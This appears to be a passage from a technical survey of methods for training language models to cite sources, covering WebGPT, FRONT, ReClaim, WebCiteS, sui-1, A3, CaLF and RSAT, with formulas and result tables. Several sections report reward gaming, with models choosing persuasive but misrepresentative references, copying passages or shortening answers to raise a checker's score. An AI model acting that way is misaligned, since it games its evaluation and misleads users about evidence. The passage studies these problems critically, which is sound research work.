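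### WebGPT: collecting references first

WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier system from OpenAI, collects its quotations before it writes the answer. It gives the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its progress, and it replies with a command, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling, finding a phrase or quoting text. The program saves a quotation only if the text is on the page, so a simple rule again ensures that it is exact. When the browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved quotations and writes an answer that cites them by number.

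GopherCite passes the user's question to a search engine, while WebGPT also has to learn what to search for and which pages to read. WebGPT learned by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations in which people answered questions with the browser it uses. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. People compared the answers on accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but the researchers used only the overall verdict for training. A well-written answer with a weak reference could therefore win. GopherCite's reward model also learns from a separate judgement that covers whether the evidence supports the answer.

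The best version of WebGPT was trained to imitate human demonstrators and chose the best of 64 answers. On ELI5 questions, people preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top Reddit answer 69% of the time, with WebGPT's references removed for fairness. They preferred it to imitation alone 68% of the time, compared with only 58% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought little further benefit. GopherCite's results on Natural Questions are similar, so for both systems much of the value of human preferences came from using them to select answers instead of to retrain the model.

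WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. One likely reason is that Nakano and colleagues told people to favour trustworthy sources, while GopherCite's raters saw a page's title but not its web address. The studies used different raters and procedures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. WebGPT still quoted unreliable sources at times, and one of its answers was that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

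Training on human preferences can also reward misleading evidence. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages a model to pick references that people will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. For example, a model could cite the one study that supports a claim and leave out several that failed to reproduce its result. A rater who sees only the chosen quotation can't tell that the other studies were left out. References also make an answer look more authoritative, so people may rely on it too much.

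### FRONT: quotations, then an answer

GopherCite and WebGPT needed very large models and tens of thousands of human judgements. FRONT, the system in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, uses LLaMA-2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and about 8,000 examples written by ChatGPT. It reverses GopherCite's order by first listing quotations from the retrieved passages, each with its passage number, and then writing an answer that cites those passages.

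After the first stage of training, the answers didn't always agree with the quotations. The second stage therefore uses pairs of answers that share the same quotations *g*. The better answer, $y_w$, comes from the training data, and a weaker model wrote the worse one, $y_l$. The training method, direct preference optimization, increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. Because both answers follow the same quotations, the terms for the quotations cancel, and the loss for each pair becomes

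$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, g)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, g)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the question with its passages, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after the first stage, σ is the function that converts a score difference into a probability, and β controls how far the model may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This stage directly trains the model to write from its quotations, but not to choose better ones.

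The researchers measured citation F1 on ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists.

| Model | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 71.2 | 48.2 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained to cite without quoting | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained to quote first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, with both stages (FRONT) | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

Quoting first helped on all three datasets, but the further gain from the second stage was about two to three times as large. The answers did not improve in the same way. On ELI5, FRONT's answers contained 9.2% of the expected claims, compared with 12.5% for ChatGPT's.

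No rule forces FRONT to quote exactly. When people checked its output, an average of 94% of its quotations on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI came from the passage it named. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent method that trains this ability directly, using a preference loss with an extra term that penalizes the model for giving the correct quotation a low probability.

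### ReClaim: one source sentence at a time

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, describe ReClaim, which alternates between evidence and claims. It selects one or more sentences from the source, writes a claim based on them, selects the next evidence, and continues until the answer is complete. Its main version uses two copies of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for different jobs. With *D* for the retrieved passages, *r* for the selected evidence and *c* for the claims, they work as follows:

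$$\text{selector: } P(r_{i+1} \mid q, D, r_1, c_1, \dots, r_i, c_i)$$

$$\text{writer: } P(c_{i+1} \mid q, r_1, c_1, \dots, r_i, c_i, r_{i+1})$$

The writer does not receive *D*. It can use only the selected sentences, the question, the text so far and what it learned in training, so it can't take a fact from one passage and cite another.

A rule ensures that the selected sentences match the source exactly. The program arranges every source sentence in a tree, token by token, and the selector can only follow a branch to its end. It therefore quotes whole sentences, which prevents partial extracts like "the bridge is unsafe for cars". All of the evidence matched the source with this rule, compared with 72% to 78% of the evidence from prompted models without it.

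Xia and colleagues also trained a single model to do both jobs, using the same examples and the same rule. Its quotations were just as exact, but they supported only 69.2% of its claims on average across three sets of questions, compared with 90.7% for the version with two models. The shared rule can't explain this difference. The researchers attribute it mainly to training the writer on the selected evidence alone.

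The 90.7% may be somewhat too high, because the support checker that scored the claims had also filtered ReClaim's training data. The gap between the two versions is less likely to be affected, because both were trained on the filtered data. In the same tests, FRONT averaged 69.9%, while a version of ReClaim built on the same base model, LLaMA-2-7B, averaged 87.4%.

Better support came with some loss of content. Xia and colleagues report that ReClaim's answers were 6% less accurate on average than those of ChatGPT with ordinary citations, with a gain on ASQA and losses on the other two sets. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in many fields, the share of key claims that the answers covered fell from 20.5% to 14.0%. The trade-off was sharper when an untrained writer simply summarized each selection. Support rose to about 96%, but on ASQA the answers contained only 33.0%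 of the expected facts, compared with 53.5% for the full system.

ReClaim's output is also more than twice as long as the answer alone, because it includes the evidence. The researchers did not train ReClaim specifically to combine several sources or draw conclusions that take more than one step. Quotations are harder to use in such cases because the reader has to work out how the claim follows from them. *GenProve* (2026) addresses this problem by having a model label each citation as a quotation, a compression of the source or an inference from it.

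## Training summarizers on citation labels made by other models

FRONT learned to cite from answers that ChatGPT had written with quotations attached. Such examples are scarce for summarization. Most datasets pair a source with a target summary but don't record which part of the source supports each sentence. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same gap in newer datasets. ALCE's reference answers have no citations, and WebCPM, a Chinese dataset of long answers, has about one citation for every three sentences.

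Paying people to add citations to training summaries is expensive, so developers often have another model add them. The summarizer may then learn that model's mistakes.

### A support checker adds the citations

Fierro and colleagues labelled the summaries in AQuAMuSe this way. Each of the dataset's 6,599 training examples has ten passages and a target summary, which is about 107 words long on average. The researchers used a support checker with 11 billion parameters to score every passage against every sentence of the target summary. The passage with the highest score became the sentence's citation:

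$$c_i = \arg\max_j \; e(p_j, s_i)$$

Here $e(p_j, s_i)$ is the checker's score for how well passage $p_j$ supports sentence $s_i$. One target summary in the paper includes a sentence with no citation, so the program apparently leaves sentences uncited when no passage supports them.

This method gives each sentence at most one citation, so it would label the bridge sentence, which needs passages A and C, with only one of them. A model trained on many such labels would learn to cite incompletely.

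The researchers inserted the passage numbers into the target summaries and fine-tuned LongT5, a three-billion-parameter model, to generate the numbered summaries. LongT5 writes the citations as ordinary tokens, without separately comparing the sentence with the passage.

### Plans made of questions

Fierro and colleagues also tested whether a plan improves the citations. Their plans, which they call blueprints, are lists of questions for the summary to answer. The model writes the plan *B* and then the summary *S* as one continuous text. With *q* for the query and *D* for the passages,

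$$P(B, S \mid q, D) = P(B \mid q, D) \times P(S \mid B, q, D)$$

For a query about the blood vessels of the lungs, the questions in one plan are which veins carry oxygenated blood to the heart and where the four main ones drain. The summary answers them in that order, with a citation after each answer.

In one version, the model writes its own questions. To create plans for training, the researchers had question-writing models propose many questions about each target summary and its individual sentences. For each sentence, a program kept the question that shared the most words with it.

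In the other version, the model copies questions from its input. The question-writing models generate questions for every passage, and a program adds five of them to the input next to that passage. To build the training plans, a classifier removes questions that the target summary doesn't answer, and the program matches the rest to sentences. Copying links each question to a passage that probably answers it, but the question-writing models must process every passage of every new input.

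### Citing did not improve support

The researchers trained LongT5 with and without citations and with each kind of plan. In the table, the support score is a checker's estimate of how many sentences the input passages support. AutoAIS and the human ratings cover only sentences with citations.

| Plan | Citations | Support score | AutoAIS | Fully supported, by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
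| None | No | 87.20 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Generated questions | No | 87.88 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Copied questions | No | 87.92 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| None | Yes | 86.73 | 72.64 | 46.91% |
| Generated questions | Yes | 88.05 | 74.16 | 49.41% |
| Copied questions | Yes | 88.01 | 74.35 | 58.28% |

Adding citations lowered the support score by about half a point without a plan and raised it by less than 0.2 with either plan. Changes this small could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that learning to cite, by itself, makes summaries more accurate. One likely reason is that the labels added citations to the target summaries without changing their wording. If a target sentence made an unsupported claim, the model still learned to write claims like it.

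Planning had a clearer effect on the citations. Human raters assessed summaries for 50 queries and judged 58.28% of the cited sentences fully supported when the model copied its questions, significantly more than in the other two versions. This improvement barely appeared in the AutoAIS scores, which differed by less than two points between the version with no plan and the one with copied questions.

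AutoAIS also accepted far more cited sentences than the raters did. For output written without a plan, it accepted 72.64%, while the raters found only 46.91% fully supported. The checker that scored the citations was trained on the same collection of inference examples as the one that labelled the training data, and the two may be the same model. If so, a summarizer that picked up the checker's errors in training would get credit for them in testing. The task's difficulty may also explain some of the gap, since the raters' agreement score was only about 70%.

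Copied questions could in principle replace citations, because the program can trace each question to the passage it came from. Fierro and colleagues tried this, but AutoAIS fell to 63.79, more than ten points below the score for citations written after each sentence. The summaries also departed from their plans, with individual sentences answering only 80% of the copied questions, compared with 94% of the generated ones. A plan therefore shows the planned content but is weaker evidence of where a finished sentence came from.

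A developer can also edit the plan before the model writes the summary. When the researchers deleted generated questions that a classifier judged unanswerable from the passages, AutoAIS rose from 74.16 to 81.25, a much larger gain than either kind of plan had produced. The summaries' overlap with the target text barely changed. This step resembles PINOCCHIO's checks, but a trained classifier decides what to reject, and it rejects planned questions instead of words.

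*CAGE* (2026) describes a newer system that plans its citations more strictly. It first maps the question to useful documents and those documents to the points of the answer. This map fixes the citations for each point before the model writes any sentences, and the system abstains from answering if the map contains no supported points. The maps used to train the system are also machine-made.

### Better citations, weaker answers

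Fierro and colleagues then tested the version with generated questions on ALCE, without training it on any of ALCE's three sets of questions. They compared it with seven systems built on ChatGPT or LLaMA models, including these:

| System | Citation F1, ASQA | Citation F1, ELI5 | Citation F1, QAMPARI | Average citation F1 | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 73.0 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 48.1 | 24.4 |
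| ChatGPT, ten condensed passages | 65.2 | 49.8 | 24.6 | 46.5 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 50.6 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 27.0 | 18.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.6 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| LongT5 with generated questions | 77.8 | 60.9 | 10.8 | 49.8 | 17.3 |

LongT5 had the best average citation F1 of the eight systems, despite being much smaller than most of them. It led on ASQA and ELI5 but came sixth on QAMPARI's list questions. Its answers contained less of the expected content than those of every system except LLaMA-13B. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LongT5, because the other systems received worked examples in their prompts. Still, a system can get a high citation score by making a few claims that are easy to support and leaving out much of the answer.

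Human raters also scored LongT5 highest on ASQA and ELI5, finding 88.11% of its cited sentences fully supported, compared with 76.51% for ChatGPT and 43.97% for Vicuna. The same LongT5 model had reached only 49.41% on AQuAMuSe with the same rating instructions, so a model's support rate on one dataset is a poor guide to its rate on another.

### WebCiteS: people choose the citations

Deng and colleagues used a model to draft summaries but had people choose the citations. They collected real queries to Sogou, a Chinese search engine, and took short excerpts from five web pages for each. Annotators highlighted the useful information, and ChatGPT summarized it. Later in the project, a fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B supplied a second draft. The annotators chose the better draft, corrected it, filled in missing information and cited every page that supported each sentence.

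Annotators made an average of about 74 single-character edits to each draft, and the finished summaries averaged only 167 characters. The project employed 27 annotators and eight inspectors, all with a month of training, and produced about 7,000 summaries. The summaries' sentences average 1.55 citations each, so a model trained on them can learn to combine sources.

The researchers then measured two kinds of error separately. A sentence has a *groundedness error* if none of the input supports it, and a *citation error* if the input supports it but the cited pages don't. The table compares models before and after fine-tuning on WebCiteS. Recall in the citation F1 here is the share of supporting pages that the model cites, which differs from ALCE's definition.

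| Model | Citation F1 | Sentences supported by their citations | Sentences supported by the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 8.4 → 74.4 | 9.8% → 79.4% | 73.4% → 87.1% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 54.1 → 76.1 | 60.0% → 81.3% | 85.0% → 89.4% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 18.6 → 67.9 | 20.8% → 71.6% | 81.0% → 81.7% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 47.4 → 69.8 | 52.3% → 74.4% | 76.2% → 81.0% |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 71.8 | 75.7% | 81.1% |

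Fine-tuning improved citations more than groundedness. For ChatGLM3-6B, citation errors fell from 25% of sentences to about 8%, while groundedness errors fell from 15% to about 11%. Baichuan2-7B's citation F1 more than tripled, but the share of its sentences supported by the input rose by only 0.7 percentage points. This is consistent with the AQuAMuSe experiment, in which learning to cite barely changed support.

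ChatGLM2-6B became much better grounded, but learning to cite may not be the reason. The annotators had also removed unsupported statements from the drafts, so the models learned from cleaner summaries. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same summaries without citations, which would separate the two effects.

After fine-tuning, ChatGLM3-6B cited better than GPT-4, but its citations still failed to support about one sentence in five. Some of these failures are probably mistakes by the automatic checker, which accepted only 87.4% of the sentences in the human-edited summaries with the annotators' own citations.

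The improvement was much smaller on longer text. When the models received whole web pages, divided into pieces of up to 512 characters, the fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B's citation F1 dropped from 76.1 to 51.9. ChatGPT's dropped less, from 67.8 to 58.2, leaving it with the higher score. The annotators had worked only with short excerpts, which may partly explain this. Dividing the same pages into pieces of up to 256 characters lowered the fine-tuned model's score further, to 42.9. Shorter citations are easier for readers to check but harder for models to get right. Yeginbergen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in tests on questions, where models generally found the relevant document but had trouble identifying the exact text that supported a claim.

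### sui-1: learning from a stronger model's summaries

The model sui-1 has to cite individual sentences in documents that can run to more than 100 pages. Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026), in *sui-1*, describe how they trained it at the company ellamind with examples written by a stronger model, known as the teacher. They prepared the examples in five steps:

1. **Label the source.** A program gives each sentence an eight-character code calculated from its text, such as a3f5e823. A summary cites a sentence by its code, and the code gives the model no clue to the sentence's position.
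2. **Write the prompt.** The prompt contains 16 to 18 rules, which require the teacher to place each code directly after the statement it supports, use each chosen code exactly once and never put two codes together.
3. **Generate the summary.** The teacher, a leading closed model that the paper does not name, plans the summary, selects sentences to cite and writes the text. If a document has more than 30,000 tokens, the teacher summarizes it in pieces and then merges the results.
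4. **Check the codes.** A program confirms that every code in the summary exists in the source. The pass rate was 95.2%.
5. **Filter for quality.** Further checks remove examples with vague statements, incoherent plans, or long stretches without citations. They also remove the 15% of examples with the least evenly spaced citations.

The process produced 22,152 training examples and 225 test examples. About three quarters of the training data is in German, and the sources include parliamentary papers, web pages and Wikipedia. Many examples include a user's instruction, such as a request for bullet points. About one in ten has an instruction that the source can't satisfy. For example, one asks how CETA, a trade agreement, affects car emissions, but the document never mentions the subject.

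The researchers used these examples to fine-tune Mistral-Small-3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The resulting model can process 100,000 tokens at once. Like the teacher, it writes a short plan before the summary, but its plan describes the summary's structure instead of listing questions.

The rules make the citations easy for a program to read, but they don't suit every claim. For example, George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out depends on two dates. If the dates are in different source sentences, the claim needs two citations, but the rules don't allow the model to put them together. The model also can't cite the same source sentence for two separate claims, even if it supports both.

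### What the 84% measures

Droste and colleagues report an overall score of 84% for sui-1, compared with 43% to 56% for four open models without the special training. A language model judged, with a yes or no for each, whether a summary avoided unsupported facts, covered the main points, was specific, followed the required format and obeyed any user instructions. The overall score is the average of the five results.

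| Model | Factual accuracy | Coverage | Specificity | Format | Instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed reference model | 95.8% | 70.5% | 98.9% | 92.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| sui-1 | 90.5% | 60.0% | 97.9% | 89.5% | 83.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.6% | 36.8% | 91.6% | 14.7% | 43.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.5% | 22.1% | 91.6% | 17.9% | 37.9% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2, before training | 90.5% | 12.6% | 93.7% | 13.7% | 38.9% | 49.9% |
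| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 4.2% | 67.4% | 41.1% | 20.0% | 42.7% |

Training raised the overall score by about 34 points, but factual accuracy stayed at 90.5%. About 44% of the gain came from format, and most of the rest came from coverage and instructions. The training therefore taught Mistral to write fuller summaries in the required form, with no measured reduction in unsupported facts. Keeping accuracy level is still an achievement, because fuller summaries make more specific claims and so have more chances for error.

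The sample also appears to be smaller than stated. Droste and colleagues say they used all 225 test examples, but 225 yes-or-no answers can't produce a score of 90.5%, since 203 out of 225 is 90.2% and 204 is 90.7%. Every score in the table fits a sample of 95. If that was the sample size, Gemma's lead over sui-1 in factual accuracy is a single summary.

None of the five questions covers whether a cited sentence supports the claim next to it. The factual accuracy question compares the summary with the whole source, so a summary could pass even if every code pointed to the wrong sentence. The 84% therefore doesn't measure citation accuracy and can't be compared with citation F1 or with the share of sentences that people judged fully supported in the AQuAMuSe study.

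The training data filters also don't test whether a cited sentence supports its claim. The code check would reject a citation to a sentence that doesn't exist, but it would accept any real sentence as evidence for any claim. The other filters check citation spacing, the plan's coherence and the amount of vague text. A teacher's mistake in choosing evidence could pass all of these checks, become a training example, and go undetected again when the judge scored the trained model.

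The paper's examples show what the checks can miss. In one, the summary states that the finance ministry has announced significant revisions to the budget framework, but the printed part of the cited sentence says only that the government has submitted a draft budget. In another, a summary of a document about environmental liability has five bullet points, and the fourth has no citation. The first has one citation, after a long passage about who pays for environmental damage and several exceptions to the rule. A reader can look up the cited sentence but would have to search the document for the source of the rest of the passage.

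The judge could also share the teacher's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) investigates this problem by training small models on text from three large ones, having the same large models judge the results, and measuring whether each judge favours the models trained on its own text. Droste and colleagues name neither their teacher nor their judge, so it is unclear how closely related the two are. They acknowledge that a language model's judgements may be systematically biased compared with people's. An unrelated judge would reduce this risk, but the more basic omission would remain unless the judge also compared each claim with its cited sentence.

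### A3: checking for support before training

In *A3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also had a stronger model, GPT-4, write the examples, but they checked whether the citations supported the text. For half of the examples, GPT-4 summarized one Wikipedia passage and then wrote a question that the summary would answer. For the other half, it wrote a question that connected several related Wikipedia passages, along with an answer that cited them.

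Working backwards from the passages makes the job easier, because GPT-4 doesn't have to find evidence for an existing question. A support checker then scored each answer by ALCE's method, and the researchers kept only those with a citation F1 of at least 0.9. This left 13,225 of the 31,823 examples. Of the 19,924 examples that another model wrote from scientific papers, only 1,275 passed. In a trial with one of the smaller models, only a strict threshold improved the results, even though it left less training data.

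The researchers added irrelevant passages to each example and shuffled the order, so that the model would learn to ignore poor search results. After supervised fine-tuning, they used direct preference optimization, as FRONT does in its second stage. A3's preferred answers were the filtered examples. The researchers generated worse answers automatically, either by adding, removing or swapping citations at random or by having a language model answer the question from irrelevant passages only.

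In the first three kinds of pair, the two answers have the same wording and differ only in their citations, so they train the model's choice of source, much as GopherCite's comparisons between genuine quotations and random sentences do. The labels cost almost nothing to produce, but they can be wrong, because a randomly added passage might support the claim.

| Model | Citation recall and precision, ASQA | Citation recall and precision, ELI5 | Expected claims covered, ELI5 |
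|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 0.7 and 1.7 | 1.4 and 2.7 | 3.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 76.8 and 75.6 | 37.6 and 36.9 | 8.6% |
| After preference training | 84.4 and 87.0 | 60.7 and 68.9 | 6.0% |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 73.0 and 76.5 | 48.5 and 53.4 | 14.2% |

By these measures, Mistral-7B learned to cite better than GPT-4, which had written its training examples. This is possible because the smaller model learns only from answers that passed the check. But preference training lowered its coverage of the expected claims on ELI5 from 8.6% to 6.0%, less than half of GPT-4's coverage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker answers are due to the model's small size, but that can't explain the decline during preference training, because the model's size didn't change.

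A3's filter performs the check that sui-1's omits, but it creates another way for training and evaluation to share errors. ALCE scores citations with the same checker that selected A3's training examples, so A3's test scores may be too high, as ReClaim's may be.

The researchers also tried a different checker as the filter, but the results do not rule this out. The scores on ASQA hardly changed, but the two training sets differed by only 290 examples out of more than 14,000. The second checker may have replaced the first only for the scientific papers, in which case the test provides little evidence about the Wikipedia examples that make up most of the data.

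Three students also reviewed 100 examples from the dataset and found the evidence sufficient in 78% of them. If the sample came from the filtered data, the checker had approved the other 22% as well. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) filters machine-made labels differently. It fine-tunes a separate model to recognize good citations and uses that model to remove weak examples written by a larger one.

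## Using a support checker to train citation, and the copying problem

A3 used a support checker once, to choose examples before training began. Other methods use one throughout training to score or select the model's own output. This gives developers far more feedback than they could collect from people. But it also teaches the model to do whatever raises the checker's score, and one of the easiest ways is to copy sentences from the source.

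### Separate rewards for facts, sentences and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions with citations. They first had it imitate cited answers from ChatGPT, because the original model attached citations to very few of its sentences. They then gave it three rewards based on ALCE's measures, each attached to a different place in the text:

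| Reward | Value | Token that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content, $R_1$ | $w_1h - w_1(n-h)$ if the answer includes *h* of *n* expected facts | The token that ends the answer |
| Citation recall, $R_2$ | $+w_2$ if the cited passages together support the sentence, $-w_2$ if not | The last token of the sentence |
| Citation precision, $R_3$ | $+w_3$ if the citation contributes support, $-w_3$ if not | The citation's closing bracket |

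All three weights were 0.2. On QAMPARI's list questions, an answer with at least five correct items lost nothing for the ones it left out. The reward for token $a_t$ is

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t)}$$

where $R_t$ is the sum of any rewards attached to that token. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $P_{\text{init}}$, its state before this stage of training.

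Suppose the four-sentence bridge summary is scored as an answer and includes all four expected facts. It earns 0.8 for content, 0.4 for three supported sentences and one unsupported one, and 0.6 for four useful citations and one useless one, for a total of 1.8. The sentence dating the bridge to 1931 loses 0.2 at its closing bracket and another 0.2 at its end, so the penalties fall close to the error. A single score for the whole answer would not show which sentence lost points.

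Huang and colleagues used the rewards for reinforcement learning and for rejection sampling, which builds an answer one sentence at a time. At each step, the program generates two continuations of each of eight partial answers and keeps the eight results with the highest total reward. The best finished answer becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Expected content, ASQA | Citation recall and precision, ASQA | Expected content, ELI5 | Citation recall and precision, ELI5 |
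|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 | 74.7 and 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 and 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B after imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 and 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 and 45.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 76.3 and 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 and 51.1 |
| With rejection sampling | 40.1 | 76.7 and 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 and 55.0 |
| With both | 40.1 | 77.8 and 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 and 60.2 |
| With both, but one overall reward per answer | 37.3 | 74.9 and 69.4 | 11.2 | 55.6 and 50.6 |

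Separate rewards worked better than a single reward on both datasets. Rejection sampling also beat reinforcement learning, but it selected examples using the same checker that ALCE uses for scoring, while reinforcement learning used a smaller checker to save time. Some of rejection sampling's advantage may therefore come from fitting ALCE's checker.

The researchers also tested the effect of removing some of the rewards, using rejection sampling and a separate model for each dataset. Without the two citation rewards, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7% to 49.5%, while the share of expected facts rose from 40.2% to 41.3% and the answers grew longer. Without the content reward, recall rose to 79.4% and the share of expected facts fell to 39.8%.

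On ExpertQA, which the model had not seen in training, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%. The model also wrote 14% fewer sentences, and a separate measure of factual accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

Huang and colleagues report that the answers became "more extractive", or closer to the passages' wording. The reward encourages this because each additional supported sentence with one useful citation adds 0.4, and the safest sentence to add is one that repeats a passage. The model still made mistakes when it paraphrased. In a sample of 30 answers, 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages, such as mistaking the title of a singer's solo album for the name of a band.

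### CaLF: filtering answers and weighting facts

CaLF, the method that Aly and colleagues developed, uses a checker without reinforcement learning. It starts with only four example answers with citations, along with about 1,000 questions and lists of the facts that a good answer should contain. It then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a varied set of cited answers, and a program makes more by swapping some of the citations.
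2. A checker scores each answer for citation recall, citation precision and coverage of the expected facts. An answer passes only if all three scores exceed a threshold, which starts at 0.9 and drops if almost nothing passes.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on the answers that pass and the four original examples.

The loop stops when the share of passing answers no longer rises, or after eight rounds. In a test on ASQA, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

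During fine-tuning, CaLF gives more weight to words that matter to the checker:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t \log p(y_t \mid q, P, y_{<t})$$

Here *q* is the question, *P* is the set of passages and $w_t$ is a weight from 0 to 1. Goyal and Durrett's training objective had a similar form, but it either counted a word or skipped it. CaLF bases its weights on Shapley values, which estimate how much each word contributes to the checker's score by comparing scores with and without that word across many combinations of the other words. In a sentence about Wright King playing Galen in a 1968 film, "Wright" and "King" get high weights and "was" gets a low one. Citation marks always get a weight of 1.

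Aly and colleagues tested three models with seven billion parameters on ASQA and ELI5. On average, CaLF raised citation F1 by 34.1 points over prompting the same models with examples, and by 15.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples. The 10.5-point gain over "state-of-the-art methods" in the paper's abstract is the gain over ChatGPT, according to the body of the paper. The gain over Self-RAG, an earlier system that trains a model to assess its own passages and claims, was 24.8 points.

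In the same results, the LongT5 model that Fierro and colleagues trained to plan with questions had an average F1 of 69.4 on the two datasets, only about three points below CaLF's 72.3, and it had not trained on either dataset's questions. But CaLF's answers were much fuller, covering 17.0% to 19.5% of the expected claims on ELI5, compared with 5.2% for LongT5.

Both parts of the method helped. With one of the three models, citation recall on ELI5 rose from 57.3% to 61.5% when the researchers added the filtered answers, and to 72.1% when they also weighted the words. The citation skill transferred only partly to new material. The same model scored a citation F1 of 73.1 on ELI5 after training on ELI5 questions, but 57.3 after training on ASQA.

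Four people, including some of the researchers, judged 180 answers. Based on their judgments, CaLF's citations had an F1 of 91.5, compared with 72.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. But on ELI5, they rated CaLF's answers less informative, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.1. The search program often found poor passages for these questions, and CaLF's answers kept to the content of those passages even when it didn't help answer the question.

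### RSAT: citing the cells of a table

In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite individual cells. The models write their reasoning in steps and give the row and column of each cell they cite. For the step "Team A had 15 wins", a model might cite the cell that contains 15.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. A program checked that each example had the right format and cited real cells, but not that the cells supported the reasoning. Droste and colleagues' checks on the examples for sui-1 also didn't test for support. The fine-tuned models learned the format almost perfectly, but their support score averaged only 0.224 out of 1.

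The second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that trained AttriCite. The model writes eight answers to each question, and each answer earns the reward

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.3R_{\text{cite}} + 0.5R_{\text{faith}} + 0.2R_{\text{pars}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

- $R_{\text{ans}}$ measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.
- $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the share of cited cells that exist in the table.
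- $R_{\text{faith}}$ is the checker's probability that the cited cells support a step, averaged over the steps.
- $R_{\text{pars}}$ is 1 if each step cites three cells or fewer, and falls to 0 at eight.
- $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is −1 if a program can't read the output, and 0 otherwise.

Across six models with one to eight billion parameters, the average support score rose from 0.224 with fine-tuning alone to 0.826. The final scores ranged from 0.480 for the smallest Llama model to 0.977 for the largest Qwen model.

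Removing $R_{\text{faith}}$ lowered the score from 0.977 to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and from 0.972 to 0.031 for Llama 8B, both below the scores after fine-tuning alone. The models still cited real cells in the correct format, so rewarding well-formed citations did not teach them to cite evidence. When $R_{\text{pars}}$ was removed, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge that they used the same checker to train and grade the models. They argue that the ablation partly answers this concern, because a model that merely exploited the checker would not depend so heavily on $R_{\text{faith}}$. But removing that reward would lower the checker's score whether the model had learned to cite evidence or to exploit the checker. They also point to an average rise of 0.09 in answer F1. But the reward included answer quality directly, and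 Qwen 7B's answers were slightly better without $R_{\text{faith}}$, at 0.635 compared with 0.619.

The outputs also shrank from about 250 tokens to between 71 and 211. Some models wrote only one step, although their training examples had three or four. A short step that repeats one cell is easy for a checker to accept. Such steps may be good, concise citation, or a way to avoid harder claims. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy leave the question open and call for a human evaluation.

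### How copying raises the reward

Aly and colleagues tested whether copying could score well on ALCE's citation measures. They submitted the retrieved passages as answers, with each passage cited as its own source. Citation recall was 98.2% and precision 98.7%, compared with 84.1% and 83.8% for CaLF. The copies averaged 628 tokens, while CaLF's answers averaged 71. When the researchers cut the copies to 100 tokens, both citation scores stayed above 96%. However, the shortened copies contained only 22.8% of the expected facts, compared with 39.9% for CaLF's answers.

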